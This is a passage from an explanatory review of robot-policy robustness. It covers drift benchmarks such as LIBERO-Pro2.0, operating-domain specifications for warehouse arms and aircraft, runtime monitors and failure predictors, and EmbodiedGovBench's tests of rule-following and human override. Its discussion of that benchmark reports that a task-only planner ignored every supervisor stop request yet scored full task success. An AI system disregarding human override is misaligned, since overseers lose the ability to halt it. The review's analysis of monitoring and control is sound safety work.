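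Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. *ΔWAM* lists two results for the older policy π₀, 53.6% from the original benchmark and 69.4% from a rerun. Under camera changes, the gap is wider, at 13.8% and 61.0%. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a 15% sample of the variants. Most teams run each variant only once, and Ma and colleagues point out that such results don't show whether a policy would succeed again under the same conditions.

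*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests changes to a robot's hardware setup at graded strengths, and moving the camera again sharply reduced success. With the camera moved at the fourth strength level, nine policies succeeded in 0% to 70% of attempts on the ten long tasks, compared with 66% to 97% without a change. Noise in the robot's readings of its own position lowered their success rates by at most 2.6 percentage points.

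### Changes before and during a task

LIBERO-Plus applies every change before the robot moves. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, from October 2026, has 22 static shifts, which stay fixed throughout an episode, and 20 runtime shifts, which begin at a chosen moment, such as just after the robot grasps an object. Some runtime shifts last, while others, such as a camera dropout, are brief. The team tested 17 policies on eight tasks, two from each LIBERO suite.

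Runtime shifts lowered success by 26.5 points on average, and by 16.7 to 32.5 points for individual policies. Static shifts lowered it by 32.1 points on average. The two sets contain different changes, and many of the runtime faults are brief, so the smaller average drop doesn't mean that robots cope better with runtime shifts.

Models with high nominal success rates did not always do well under drift. FastWAM had the second-best nominal rate, 97.8%, but fell to 70.1% under runtime shifts, behind π₀.₅, which fell from 93.3% to 73.8%. FastWAM also had the largest drop under static shifts, 41.8 points. Image faults such as noise or blur contributed to this drop, cutting its success to 0% or 1% in three of the four suites. LingBot-VA had the best rate both nominally (98.5%) and under runtime shifts (81.8%), but came third under static shifts.

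Some static shifts have a runtime counterpart, in which the same kind of change happens during the task instead of before it. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the receiving object, such as a basket, had moved before the start, and in 29.2% when it moved after the grasp. Camera changes showed the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success for a static change and 60.8% for a change during the task. A basket that moves after the grasp requires a new plan while the robot is carrying the object, whereas a camera that moves late has less time to disrupt the policy. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the paired changes may differ in strength and some of the camera movements are temporary.

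The result for the basket also depends heavily on a few tasks. Most of LingBot-VA's loss comes from LIBERO-Object, where success fell from 95% to 0% on two tasks. In LIBERO-Spatial, LingBot-VA did slightly better when the receiver moved late. π₀.₅ did better overall with the late move, at 77% compared with 64%. The experiment shows that a static test can't replace a runtime test, but it doesn't establish which is generally harder.

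### A timing fault that defeats most policies

One static shift, which disturbs timing for the whole episode, reduced 15 of the 17 policies to 5% success or less, and most of those to zero. It adds a fixed delay or changes how often the robot acts, how often it replans, or how many actions it executes before replanning. A brief delay did far less harm, leaving π₀.₅ at 87.5% success and OpenVLA-OFT at 79.6%.

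The paper doesn't give a cause, but a constant delay can make a robot overcorrect. Suppose the gripper is 10 millimetres to the left of a box, and at each step the policy commands a move equal to the full gap shown in the image. With current images, one step closes the gap. If each image is one step old, the first step brings the gripper to the box, but the next image still shows the original gap, so the gripper moves 10 millimetres too far. It then swings from side to side without settling. If the policy corrected only half the visible gap at each step, the swings would die out. A brief period of delay ends before many such errors accumulate.

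LingBot-VA succeeded in 86.7% of attempts under the timing fault, and X-VLA in 71.7%, so the tasks remained possible. But because nearly every policy scored zero, the test can't show which of them would tolerate a milder delay.

### Withholding new images

To find out whether policies use what they see after a change, the LIBERO-Pro2.0 team compared live images with frozen ones. In the frozen condition, the policy kept receiving the last image from before the change, for an eighth of the steps that the task normally takes. Freezing images can also harm a robot when nothing has changed, so the team subtracted that effect:

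G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen)

S₁ is the success rate with the change and S₀ the rate without it. When the target object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of attempts with live images and 0% with frozen ones. Without a change, the rates were 97.1% and 45.6%. G is therefore (5.4 − 0) − (97.1 − 45.6), or about −46 points. Because the policy rarely succeeded after the object moved, even with live images, freezing them could lower its success rate by at most 5.4 points. The negative G therefore doesn't mean that new images were useless or harmful.

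When the simulator moved a carried object to another spot, as if the robot had dropped it, π₀.₅ recovered in 65.3% of attempts with live images but only 19.4% with frozen ones. When the camera moved, π₀.₅ did better with frozen images, succeeding in 38.8% of attempts compared with 16.3% with live ones. Frozen images also helped when a camera stream dropped out.

When an obstacle appeared in the arm's path, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 50.0% of attempts with frozen images and 9.0% with live ones. Seeing an unfamiliar object may have disrupted the policy more than the physical obstruction did. The success test checks only whether the robot completed the task, so an attempt could count as a success even if the arm brushed against the obstacle.

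Replanning more often from new images did not reliably improve task success. Across five policies and five runtime shifts, success averaged 21.6% when the robot executed each action chunk in full, 24.1% when it replanned after half of each chunk, and 19.2% when it replanned after about an eighth.

### Combined changes

Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each condition. Their measure of interaction is negative when s₁₁ · s₀₀ < s₁₀ · s₀₁, where s₀₀ is the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ are the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ is the rate with both. It compares the combined effect with what independent effects would produce, as was done for dim light and red objects in the experiments by Jadhav and colleagues. The measure was consistently negative, so the paired changes reduced success more than they would have if their effects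 were independent.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a sharper drop in success when two changes are combined. Five policies each succeeded in at least 69.6% of attempts with a tighter or repositioned opening, and in at least 86.7% with a recoloured object. With both changes, their success rates fell to between 9.2% and 12.9%.

These figures may reflect the test more than the policies. Five quite different policies all scored close to 12.5%, which is what a policy would score if it succeeded on one of the eight tasks and failed the other seven. The combined scenes may have made most of the tasks impossible, and the reported human review covered only the single changes. Success was also far higher under some combinations than under one of their component changes alone. For example, π₀.₅ succeeded in 19.8% of attempts when an object blocked the receiving area, but in 73.8% when the robot's joints were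 displaced as well. Adding a disturbance should not help that much, so the combined tests probably used different settings from the single ones. The paired trials by Fei and colleagues are better evidence that harms compound.

### Training on changed scenes

LIBERO-Pro2.0 describes fine-tuning π₀.₅ on 800 unchanged demonstrations and 800 with changes from five of the benchmark's static–runtime pairs. On the eight test tasks, which appeared only in the unchanged demonstrations, average success under these changes rose from 47.9% to 70.1%.

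About two-thirds of this gain came from obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. The average gain for the other four pairs was under 9 points. With camera changes, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. The policy learned to handle a familiar kind of change in new tasks, but the experiment did not test whether it could handle new kinds of change.

Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with changes like those in LIBERO-Plus. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the training views differed from the test views by only 5°. Success from changed starting positions, which the training data did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, the extra training brought no overall gain under static shifts. The policy with it succeeded in 59.2% of attempts, compared with 59.3% for the corresponding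 policy without it, and in only 9.6% under the static camera change.

The two benchmarks probably disturb different cameras. In LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT did much worse under camera changes without its wrist camera than with it. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, the version without a wrist camera did better, with 65.0% success against 15.4% for the version with one. This suggests that the static camera change there mainly affected the wrist view, which could also help explain why π₀.₅ scored 75.4% under camera changes in LIBERO-Plus and 0% in LIBERO-Pro2.0. A claim that a policy is robust to camera changes therefore means little unless the tester states which camera moved and how far.

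### From a benchmark score to a robot in service

A model's average success rate across all shifts depends on how the tester weights them. LIBERO-Pro2.0's static average gives about equal weight to each of 22 kinds of shift, of which eight concern the objects and the space around them and only one concerns timing. On this average, MolmoAct2 comes first with 71.2% and LingBot-VA third with 68.7%. If the six categories of shift counted equally, LingBot-VA would lead with 76.0% and MolmoAct2 would fall to fourth with 65.6%. A warehouse operator would need to weight each shift by how often it occurs there, giving no weight to reworded instructions if nobody rewords them.

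The average drop of 26.5 points also depends on how strong the chosen changes are, so it doesn't predict how much success a particular robot will lose. The measurements have a wide margin of error too. Most of LIBERO-Pro2.0's scores for one shift in one suite are multiples of a sixtieth, which implies 60 attempts on two tasks. With 60 independent attempts, a success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way, and two tasks can't represent everything a robot arm does. LIBERO-Plus has far more variants, but they derive from only 40 tasks. *GenPA* accounts for the limited number of tasks in its own comparisons by resampling whole tasks, rather than single attempts, to calculate confidence intervals.

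Simulation omits some of the changes that matter most over a robot's long service life. LIBERO-Pro2.0 does not vary mass, friction, stiffness or damping, so its scores are of little use for predicting how worn gripper pads or loose joints affect task success. It represents a dropped object by placing it at a new spot, without simulating the fall.

Real-robot tests from 2026 are much smaller. In *ΔWAM*, two robots performed five tasks under changes such as coloured light, new backgrounds or new layouts. Each condition had three trials, scored by progress through the task. At moving ingredients, π₀.₅ scored 0.73 under standard conditions, 0.53 under red light and 0.10 under green light, although it had succeeded in 96.9% of the simulated light variants. At wiping a whiteboard, ΔWAM fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the background changed, despite scoring 94.1% on simulated backgrounds. With three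 trials, one bad attempt can lower a score by up to 0.33, so these results are weak evidence about either policy, but they suggest that a good simulated score may not carry over to a real room. The camera test by Han and colleagues gives firmer evidence of a loss, with 60 real attempts before the camera moved and 60 after, but it covers only one kind of change.

None of these benchmarks follows a robot through months of work. Their results can be used to estimate how often a policy succeeds after a camera has turned by 3°, but not how many weeks a bracket takes to slip that far, or how much dust and wear have built up by then. Slow drift also tends to begin with small losses, which are hard to detect. If the success rate falls from 99% to 98%, the robot drops twice as many boxes, but an operator would need about 2,300 attempts before the change and another 2,300 after it to have an 80% chance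 of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level.

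## Specifying operating bounds and testing whether a robot respects them

A benchmark can estimate how much a robot's success rate falls when its camera angle changes or the lighting dims. The operator still has to decide how much change to allow before the robot slows down, stops or calls for help. Engineers usually record the permitted conditions as the robot's operational design domain (ODD), a practice that began in automated driving. SAE International's standard J3016 defines an ODD as the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including the place, time of day, weather and type of road. A driverless taxi's ODD might cover one city's streets by day and night but exclude snow.

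Other industries have adopted the term. The European aviation regulator applies it to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026). A German specification from 2025 applies it to railways. In every industry, an ODD lists attributes with their allowed ranges and gives rules for how the attributes depend on one another.

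### Writing the list

The carmaker Renault wants a vision model to sort photographs of car welds so that human inspectors have fewer to check. Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, the 2025 brief for a contest on this task, allows image brightness between 60 and 140, a weld rotated by up to 10° either way, and a part displaced by up to 5 millimetres, or about 100 pixels. If an image falls outside these operating bounds, the model should output "unknown" and an operator inspects the weld.

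Even a list this short can contain an error. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) presents the example to railway engineers with a rotation limit of 30°. *Renault Welding inspection*, a later description of the same task by the European Trustworthy AI Foundation, again gives 10°, so the 30° is probably a copying error. A photograph rotated by 20° would go to a person under the 10° limit but to the model under the 30° limit.

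The brightness limit is also poorly specified, because the brief gives it in lumens, which measure the light a lamp emits, not the brightness of an image. When contestants asked about it, the organisers replied in Confiance AI's *FAQ* that the real limit for both light and blur is whether a person can still see the weld. They also chose test images that were clearly inside or clearly outside the ODD, so the contest doesn't test how a model handles borderline images.

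For the hypothetical warehouse arm, the list might look like this:

| Attribute | Allowed range | Where the reading comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task and tool | Shelving closed boxes with the two-finger gripper | Work order and tool code |
| Light over the belt | 300 to 800 lux | Light meter beside the belt |
| Box width | Up to 60 mm | Stock database |
| Box weight | Up to 3 kg | Scale under the belt |
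| Belt speed | Up to 0.2 m/s | Belt controller |
| Camera angle | Within 0.5° of its calibrated angle | Fixed marker in the image |
| Added image delay | Up to 20 ms | Timestamps |
| Friction of gripper pads | At least 0.5 | Weekly pull test |
| People | Nobody within 1.5 m | Floor scanner |

Some of these ranges follow from the task. A gripper that opens to 80 millimetres has 10 millimetres of clearance on each side of a 60-millimetre box. If the camera rotates by half a degree, the gripper's position is off by about 5 millimetres at a distance of 0.6 metres, and 20 milliseconds of added delay adds another 4 millimetres of error when the belt is moving at full speed. If the limits on rotation or delay were wider, the gripper could hit the box while every reading was still in range.

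Broad labels such as "indoor operation" leave out most of what matters for a robot arm, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the research group SparkLab and several universities. It recommends listing the robot's configuration, tools, payloads, types of object, workspace, kinds of contact, distance to people, communications, tasks and supervision. A test with one gripper or payload does not support the use of another.

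Setting a separate range for each condition can also permit a bad combination. With the 20-newton grip described earlier, new pads hold about 3.3 kilograms, but pads worn to a friction coefficient of 0.5 hold about 2 kilograms. A 2.5-kilogram box held by worn pads is within every range in the table but slips. The ODD therefore needs a rule that lowers the weight limit as the pads wear.

### Stated conditions and what the model can do

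People can state limits on rain, speed or place, but a learned model may fail well within them or keep working far beyond them. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three sets of inputs: those the ODD permits, those that resemble the training data, and those the model gets right. Nobody can draw the third set exactly, because that would require the correct answer for every possible input. Comparing the first two gives four cases, shown here for the warehouse arm:

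| | Familiar to the policy | Unfamiliar to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Brown box at 500 lux, as in the demonstrations | Red box at 500 lux, when every demonstration used brown ones |
| Outside the ODD | Brown box at 900 lux, which some demonstrations included | Red box at 50 lux |

The upper right case is the most troublesome, because a check against the ODD does not detect it. Earlier experiments contain several examples. The policy trained to pick up a pear usually failed when the pear lay between training positions, although any sensible workspace limit would include the space between them. π₀.₅ did badly under green light, and a limit in lux does not restrict colour.

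In the lower left case, the policy may work well, and stopping the arm reduces output. The operator may still have good reason to keep the limit, because an ODD can serve purposes other than protecting the model from unfamiliar images. For instance, the light may be that strong only when a loading door is open and visitors can walk in.

Robots can also fail in familiar conditions. SmolVLA failed in 17% of attempts at the bowl tasks when nothing had been changed, so robots need other safeguards even in the upper left case.

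Dario and colleagues tested these distinctions on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD requires the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent of 2.2° to 3.8°, with further limits on its sideways position and its roll, pitch and yaw. The runway must be fully visible, in clear daylight. Training data are supposed to represent the ODD, but only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the public training set (64%) met the limits on position and attitude. Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training.

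They then tested the model on 2,212 simulated images of other runways, with a monitor that rejected any image taken outside those limits. The model made an error on about 20% of the images. Of all the images, the monitor rejected 4.6% that the model got wrong and 15.9% that it got right. The error rate was therefore 22% (4.6 / 20.5) outside the limits and 20% (15.6 / 79.5) inside them, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The limits describe a proper approach to a runway, but in this test they were almost useless for predicting where the model would fail.

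The monitor could not check the requirement for clear daylight because the dataset does not record the weather. When the team added strong noise to the images, the error rate rose to 82%, but the recorded positions stayed the same and so did the monitor's decisions. Detecting that kind of change requires checking the image itself, for example with a statistical score for unfamiliar inputs.

### Limits from expert analysis

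Experts usually start from what could go wrong. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) describe the process for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They first list what the car must be able to do and the conditions each ability depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for example, depends on the weather, the lighting and the angle of the sun. They then take a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace its causes in a fault tree, a diagram that splits an event into the events that could produce it. From each basic cause they derive something to measure, such as rain in centimetres per hour or visibility in metres.

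This analysis explains why an attribute is on the list, but not where its limit should be. The paper's table divides rain, fog and speed into bands, such as "light" rain below 0.25 centimetres an hour, but together the bands cover every possible value, so they exclude no conditions. To find limits, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance fitted a decision tree to simulated drives. The tree produces rules that place a combination of conditions inside or outside the ODD.

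Some of the resulting rules make little sense. One excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h for certain combinations of light, visibility and sun angle. Another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same conditions, provided the rain is not too heavy. In heavier rain, the rules allow visibility up to about 2.6 kilometres and exclude anything clearer. A safety engineer would have to question such rules before using them, because a fitted rule can reflect gaps or coincidences in the simulated drives.

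### Limits drawn from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues go further and derive the whole domain from data. They treat each recorded operating condition as a point, with one coordinate for each attribute, and place a bell-shaped curve on it. For a single attribute, the curve for a recorded value xᵢ is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2wᵢ²),

where wᵢ sets the curve's width. It equals 1 at the recorded value and falls towards 0 further away. The method then combines the n curves into one score:

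α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − αₙ(x)).

A condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Suppose the warehouse log contains only two light levels, 400 and 500 lux, each with a curve of width 50 lux, and the threshold is 0.5. At 450 lux, each curve has a value of 0.61 and the combined score is 1 − 0.39², or about 0.85, so 450 lux is inside the domain. At 600 lux, the score is only about 0.14, so 600 lux is outside.

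The data also determine the widths and the threshold. The method makes the curves wide enough to bridge the gaps between recorded points that lie close together, and it gives isolated points narrower curves. It sets the threshold using conformal prediction, which holds back some recorded points and picks a value that would wrongly exclude at most a chosen share of new points like them, such as 10%. Engineers can also supply conditions they know are outside the operating bounds, and the method then narrows the nearby curves until the score at each of those conditions is low enough.

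The simplest alternative is a convex hull, the tightest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. If the warehouse has records from 300 to 400 lux at night and from 700 to 800 lux by day, the hull also includes everything between 400 and 700 lux, where there is no data. Christensen and colleagues compared the two approaches on data for a system that prevents mid-air collisions, after removing one region of flight conditions. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region, and the bell curves accepted 4.2%. Supplying the region's recorded points as known exclusions reduced the bell curves' figure to 0.55%.

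In two-dimensional tests, the method was about as accurate as the best of several established ways to enclose a cloud of points. Its main advantage is for certification, because it gives the same result regardless of the order of the data or the units used.

The derived domain can also miss much of the true one. The team could check this for the aircraft system because its full domain was known. The method accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, even though its threshold was meant to exclude at most 10% of valid conditions. The 10% limit applies to conditions that arise as often as they did in the recordings, but many of the test conditions came from parts of the domain that the recorded flights rarely or never reached. Almost everything the method accepted was valid, so its errors were mostly on the cautious side.

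A more basic limitation is that the method finds where data are plentiful, which may not be where operation is safe. Christensen and colleagues point out that an unsafe condition stays inside the domain if it appears in the data without a label. They did not test what happens when conditions shift between development and use. Suppose the warehouse operator recalculates the domain every month from the latest logs while the lamp slowly fades. Each month's dim readings would extend the domain a little further, so the check would never raise an alarm, even if the arm dropped more boxes.

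It makes sense to set operating limits using both experts and data, because experts can exclude a hazard that has never occurred and data can reveal combinations that no expert thought to list. Limits from either source take work to change. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that if engineers respond to drift by retraining a model, they must also revise and revalidate its ODD, which is slow and expensive on a railway.

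### From a limit to a working check

A row in a table does not stop a robot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sets out what each monitored condition needs before a system can act on it: the assumption behind the limit, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response, the deadline for that response, and the person or component with authority to confirm or resolve the problem. Two rows of the warehouse table might become:

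| | Light over the belt | People near the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Engineers tested the policy only at 300 to 800 lux | The arm cannot reach anyone before it stops |
| Signal | Light meter, once a second | Floor scanner, ten times a second |
| Threshold | Outside the range for three readings in a row | Anyone within 1.5 m |
| Response | Finish placing the box, then pause | Stop the arm |
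| Deadline | Before the next pick | 0.7 s after the person crosses the line |
| Responsible | Shift technician replaces the lamp | Safety controller stops the arm, shift leader restarts it |

The deadline in the last column follows from the speeds. If a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second and the arm moves towards them at its limit of 0.5, the gap of 1.5 metres closes in 1.5 / 2.1, or about 0.7 seconds. The scanner may take 0.1 seconds to produce its next reading. If the arm then needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the software has about 0.3 seconds to recognise the person and issue the command. A monitor that sends images to a remote server and waits a second for an answer would be too late, however accurate it was.

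The survey also recommends checking the conditions before and during each task. Depending on the result, the system might allow the task, allow it at a lower speed, refuse it, or ask a person. Slow drift may never cross a single threshold, so the survey suggests watching for trends such as more frequent replanning, tasks taking longer, or declining grasp quality. Monitors can also fail, for example when a reading is stale or a network connection drops, and their designers should specify what the robot does then. If the warehouse's light meter stops sending data, the arm should not keep running on the basis of the last reading.

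### Testing the response to drift

Most robot benchmarks only measure whether the robot completes its task. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether a system stays within its rules and remains under control. It defines seven areas and tests five of them: forbidden actions, runtime drift, recovery from faults, software upgrades and human override. Each area has 25 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. In the drift scenarios, a sensor degrades, delays increase or the state of one of the robot's skills changes partway through a task. About 30% of these scenarios contain two such changes in sequence.

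The benchmark defines three measures for drift. The drift detection rate is the share of drifts that the system detects. The governed continuation rate measures how often the system keeps operating within its rules after a drift, and the third measure counts rule violations while the system is degraded.

The test compared four systems. The first imitates SayCan, a 2022 method in which a language model proposes actions and a separate score estimates whether the robot can carry each one out. The second, a task-only planner, picks whatever seems most likely to complete the task. The third, the governed planner, is the same planner with a log and added checks for permissions, drift and software versions. The fourth imitates Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a program that calls the robot's skills. The table shows the results of the drift scenarios, using the paper's abbreviations.

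| | SayCan-style | Task-only | Governed | Code-as-Policies-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift detection rate (DDR) | 84% | 56% | 88% | 88% |
| DAR, not defined | 84% | 56% | 88% | 56% |
| DPI, lower is better | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Tasks completed | 100% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

DAR, in the last column, is probably the rate at which a system adapts to drift. The Code-as-Policies-style system detected as many drifts as the governed planner but, if this reading is right, adapted to far fewer. It also had the worst DPI. Detecting a degraded sensor does not make a robot safer if the robot then carries on as before.

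That reading is uncertain, because the reported measures differ from the defined ones. The governed continuation rate is missing from the results. Qin and colleagues describe DPI as policy violations in one place and policy interventions in another. These are nearly opposites, since an intervention could be what the rules require. An arrow marks low values as better, which suggests that DPI measures violations. The drift detection rate for the Code-as-Policies-style system is also inconsistent, at 40% in the text and 88% in the results table. The system detected 40% of the software upgrades in a different set of scenarios, so the two detection rates may have been mixed up.

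Neither imitation is the original method. SayCan learns from experience how likely each skill is to succeed. The stand-in uses a simplified score, about 0.85 for skills in its repertoire and 0.15 for others, and detects drift because this score falls when conditions degrade. Its 84% therefore depends on how Qin and colleagues programmed the score and is weak evidence about SayCan. All four systems choose among whole skills such as "pick" or "navigate". None is a VLA, so the test doesn't show whether a VLA would detect a turned camera.

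The number of scenarios is also small. The governed planner detected drift in 22 of 25 (88%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 96%. The SayCan-style system detected it in 21, despite having no drift detector. A difference of one scenario is no evidence that the governed planner's detector works better than an incidental drop in a score. The task-only planner detected drift in 14, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance, but the paper does not explain how a planner without any drift check detected those 14.

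The results also lack a false-alarm rate. A system that always reported drift would score 100% for detection, and only its lower task completion might reveal this. The results don't include the time to detection either, although Qin and colleagues list it as a possible measure. For the warehouse arm, an alarm two seconds after someone steps into its path would count as a detection but come too late.

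The benchmark's overall score obscures the drift results. It averages four component scores, and the one that should include drift also covers recovery from faults. The task-only planner scored 0.998 out of 1 on this component, despite missing 11 of 25 drifts. Its single rule violation during recovery would account for exactly the missing 0.002 if it took a quarter off the score for one of 125 scenarios, so the missed drifts apparently did not lower the score at all. The governed planner's higher overall score, 0.94 against 0.58 to 0.72 for the others, is therefore not evidence that it handles drift better.

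The governed planner completed 87 of 125 tasks, compared with 112 for the task-only planner. Qin and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to recovery and human override, but in their results override accounts for 12 of the 25 tasks and recovery for only 1. Upgrades account for another 5, forbidden actions for 4 and drift for 3. In the override scenarios, a supervisor may order the robot to stop, and stopping may leave the task unfinished. The governed planner obeyed every request. The task-only planner detected none of them, finished every task and scored 100% for task success.

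Some of the other losses come from scenarios with no perfect answer. In about a fifth of the cases, the rules conflict, a human reviewer takes too long to reply, or the log has a gap. When one rule forbids using the stove and another allows it, the governed planner takes the cautious option and may have to give up the task. In the drift scenarios, it missed three drifts and left three tasks unfinished, but the paper does not report whether these were the same three scenarios. If they were different, the planner gave up the tasks after detecting the drift, which may have been the right decision, rather than failing at tasks where it had missed the drift.

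## Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and coming failures

A runtime monitor tracks a robot as it works and raises an alarm when some condition is met. For the warehouse arm, one monitor might check whether current camera images resemble the training data, and another might estimate whether the arm is about to drop a box. One can raise an alarm when the other doesn't, because the arm may shelve an unfamiliar red box without trouble and drop a familiar brown one.

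### Distance from the training data

The simplest checks for unfamiliar inputs work on the image itself. For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues calculate each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edge detail and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). Their monitor rejects an image if any of the four values is more extreme than in almost all training images. This takes little compute and needs no access to the model. However, the monitor would probably miss a pear moved to a part of the table where it never appeared in training, because all four values would barely change.

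Many monitors therefore use features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image on the way to its output. Engineers run the training images through the network and record the average feature vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new feature vector z is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

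Suppose the only two features are the brightness of the box and of the belt, each measured in standard deviations from its average. In training, both rose and fell with the lamp, so their correlation is 0.8. In one new image, both are 2 standard deviations above average, as under a strong lamp. In another, the box is 2 above and the belt 2 below. The two images are the same straight-line distance from the average, but D² is about 4.4 for the first and 40 for the second, because the formula gives more weight to combinations that were rare in training than to variation that was common.

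Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, apply this distance to the last layer of a VLA. That layer has a separate feature vector for each action in a chunk, so they calculate μ and Σ for each position in the chunk and take the largest distance. The VLAs they tested build their actions from random noise, which also affects the features. The monitor always uses the same noise, so the distance changes only when the observation does. To prepare the monitor, engineers must run the fine-tuning data through the policy, which took about an hour for one task. A warehouse that bought a policy without its fine-tuning data could not set up the monitor.

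Features also depend on both the image and how the model processed it. Dario and colleagues point out that an unusual feature vector may come from an odd image or from a model error on an ordinary one. A technician therefore can't tell from an alarm based on features alone whether cleaning the lens will help.

### Comparing a recent batch with an older one

Checking one input at a time is a poor way to detect slow change. Suppose the light over the belt averages 500 lux with a standard deviation of 50, and a monitor raises an alarm below 350. If the average fades to 450, about 98% of readings still pass. But the average of 100 independent readings has a standard error of 5 lux, so it would clearly reveal the 50-lux drop. The readings have to come from different episodes or days, because consecutive video frames are too alike to count as independent.

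Comparing averages misses changes that leave the average where it was, as when half the images become darker and half brighter. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions. It starts from a similarity between two inputs, such as k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / 2w²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a reference batch of inputs x and a recent batch of inputs y, the score is

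MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

If the reference batch holds the values 0 and 1, the recent batch holds 2 and 3, and w is 1, the average similarity is 0.80 within each batch and 0.22 between them. The score is 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.44, or about 1.16. It would be 0 if the batches were identical. Real batches always differ a little, so the monitor can shuffle the two together, split them at random many times and recalculate the score each time. If the true split scores higher than 95% of the random ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

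A batch test is poor at finding a single odd input. If one image in a hundred shows a ladder across the belt, the averages hardly change. The test is also slow because it needs enough new data. Jadhav and colleagues used an MMD test to decide when to retrain a failure monitor. On the simulated bowl tasks, it reacted a median of 17 episodes late. On recorded runs of real arms, it reacted for only one of four policies. The test needed 30 reference runs, but only 15 came before the change, so the reference batch included runs from after it.

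Worn motors may not show in any single image, so another option is to compare movements. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) treats each episode as a string of visited states and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an old string into a new one. If the arm used to pass through zones A, B, C and D and now needs two steps to cross B, ABCD becomes ABBCD, a distance of one insertion. Episodes also differ by chance, so this method too must compare many old episodes with many recent ones.

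### Unfamiliar inputs often end in success

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) measured how well unfamiliar inputs predict failure. They ran OpenVLA on ten LIBERO tasks, with 1,400 episodes under seven kinds of change taken from LIBERO-Plus. They then used a classifier to detect, from the first image and the instruction, whether the conditions had changed. It reached an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means it scored a randomly chosen changed input higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one 94.5% of the time.

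The classifier's training data did not include the test tasks, but it did include examples of all seven kinds of change. A distance score that used only unchanged examples reached 0.818, which is probably a better guide to how such a monitor would handle an unanticipated change. The classifier also runs only once, before the robot moves, so it cannot detect if a camera is knocked during the task.

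OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 changed episodes. At its standard threshold, the classifier flagged 1,184 of the 1,400, of which 604 failed and 580 succeeded. Stopping the arm at every flag would have prevented almost as many successes as failures, and 45 failures would still have gone unflagged. The kind of change only roughly predicts the outcome. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% for new layouts to 77.5% for camera changes, and every kind of change produced both successes and failures.

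Predicting failure therefore requires evidence about what the policy is doing. Researchers have tried four main sources: how much the policy's possible actions differ, whether its successive plans match, what its internal features look like, and how small changes to its weights affect its actions.

### Disagreement among sampled actions

Many policies generate each action chunk from random noise, so the same image can lead to different chunks. A monitor can draw several chunks and measure how much they differ. Variance is a misleading measure here, because a policy may have two good options. Suppose ten samples are split evenly between passing an obstacle 10 centimetres to the left and 10 to the right. Their variance is 100 square centimetres, although each sample is a sensible plan. Ten samples spread evenly over a 9-centimetre range show no clear plan, but their variance is only about 8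 square centimetres.

FIPER, a method from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), uses entropy instead. It divides space into bins and measures how widely the samples spread over them. With one-centimetre bins, the left-or-right samples fill two bins and have an entropy of 1 bit, while the scattered ones fill ten bins and have 3.3 bits.

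FIPER also checks for unfamiliar observations. It trains a network on data from successful episodes to reproduce the outputs of a second network, whose random weights stay fixed. The two networks' outputs tend to differ on unfamiliar data. FIPER raises an alarm only if both the entropy and this difference, summed over a recent window, exceed their thresholds.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, two of them with real robots. It caught 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful episodes. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, it caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. The average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm was 78% for FIPER and 69% for the best earlier method. These figures may be somewhat optimistic for all the methods, because the team chose window lengths and threshold types based on results from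 the same five tasks.

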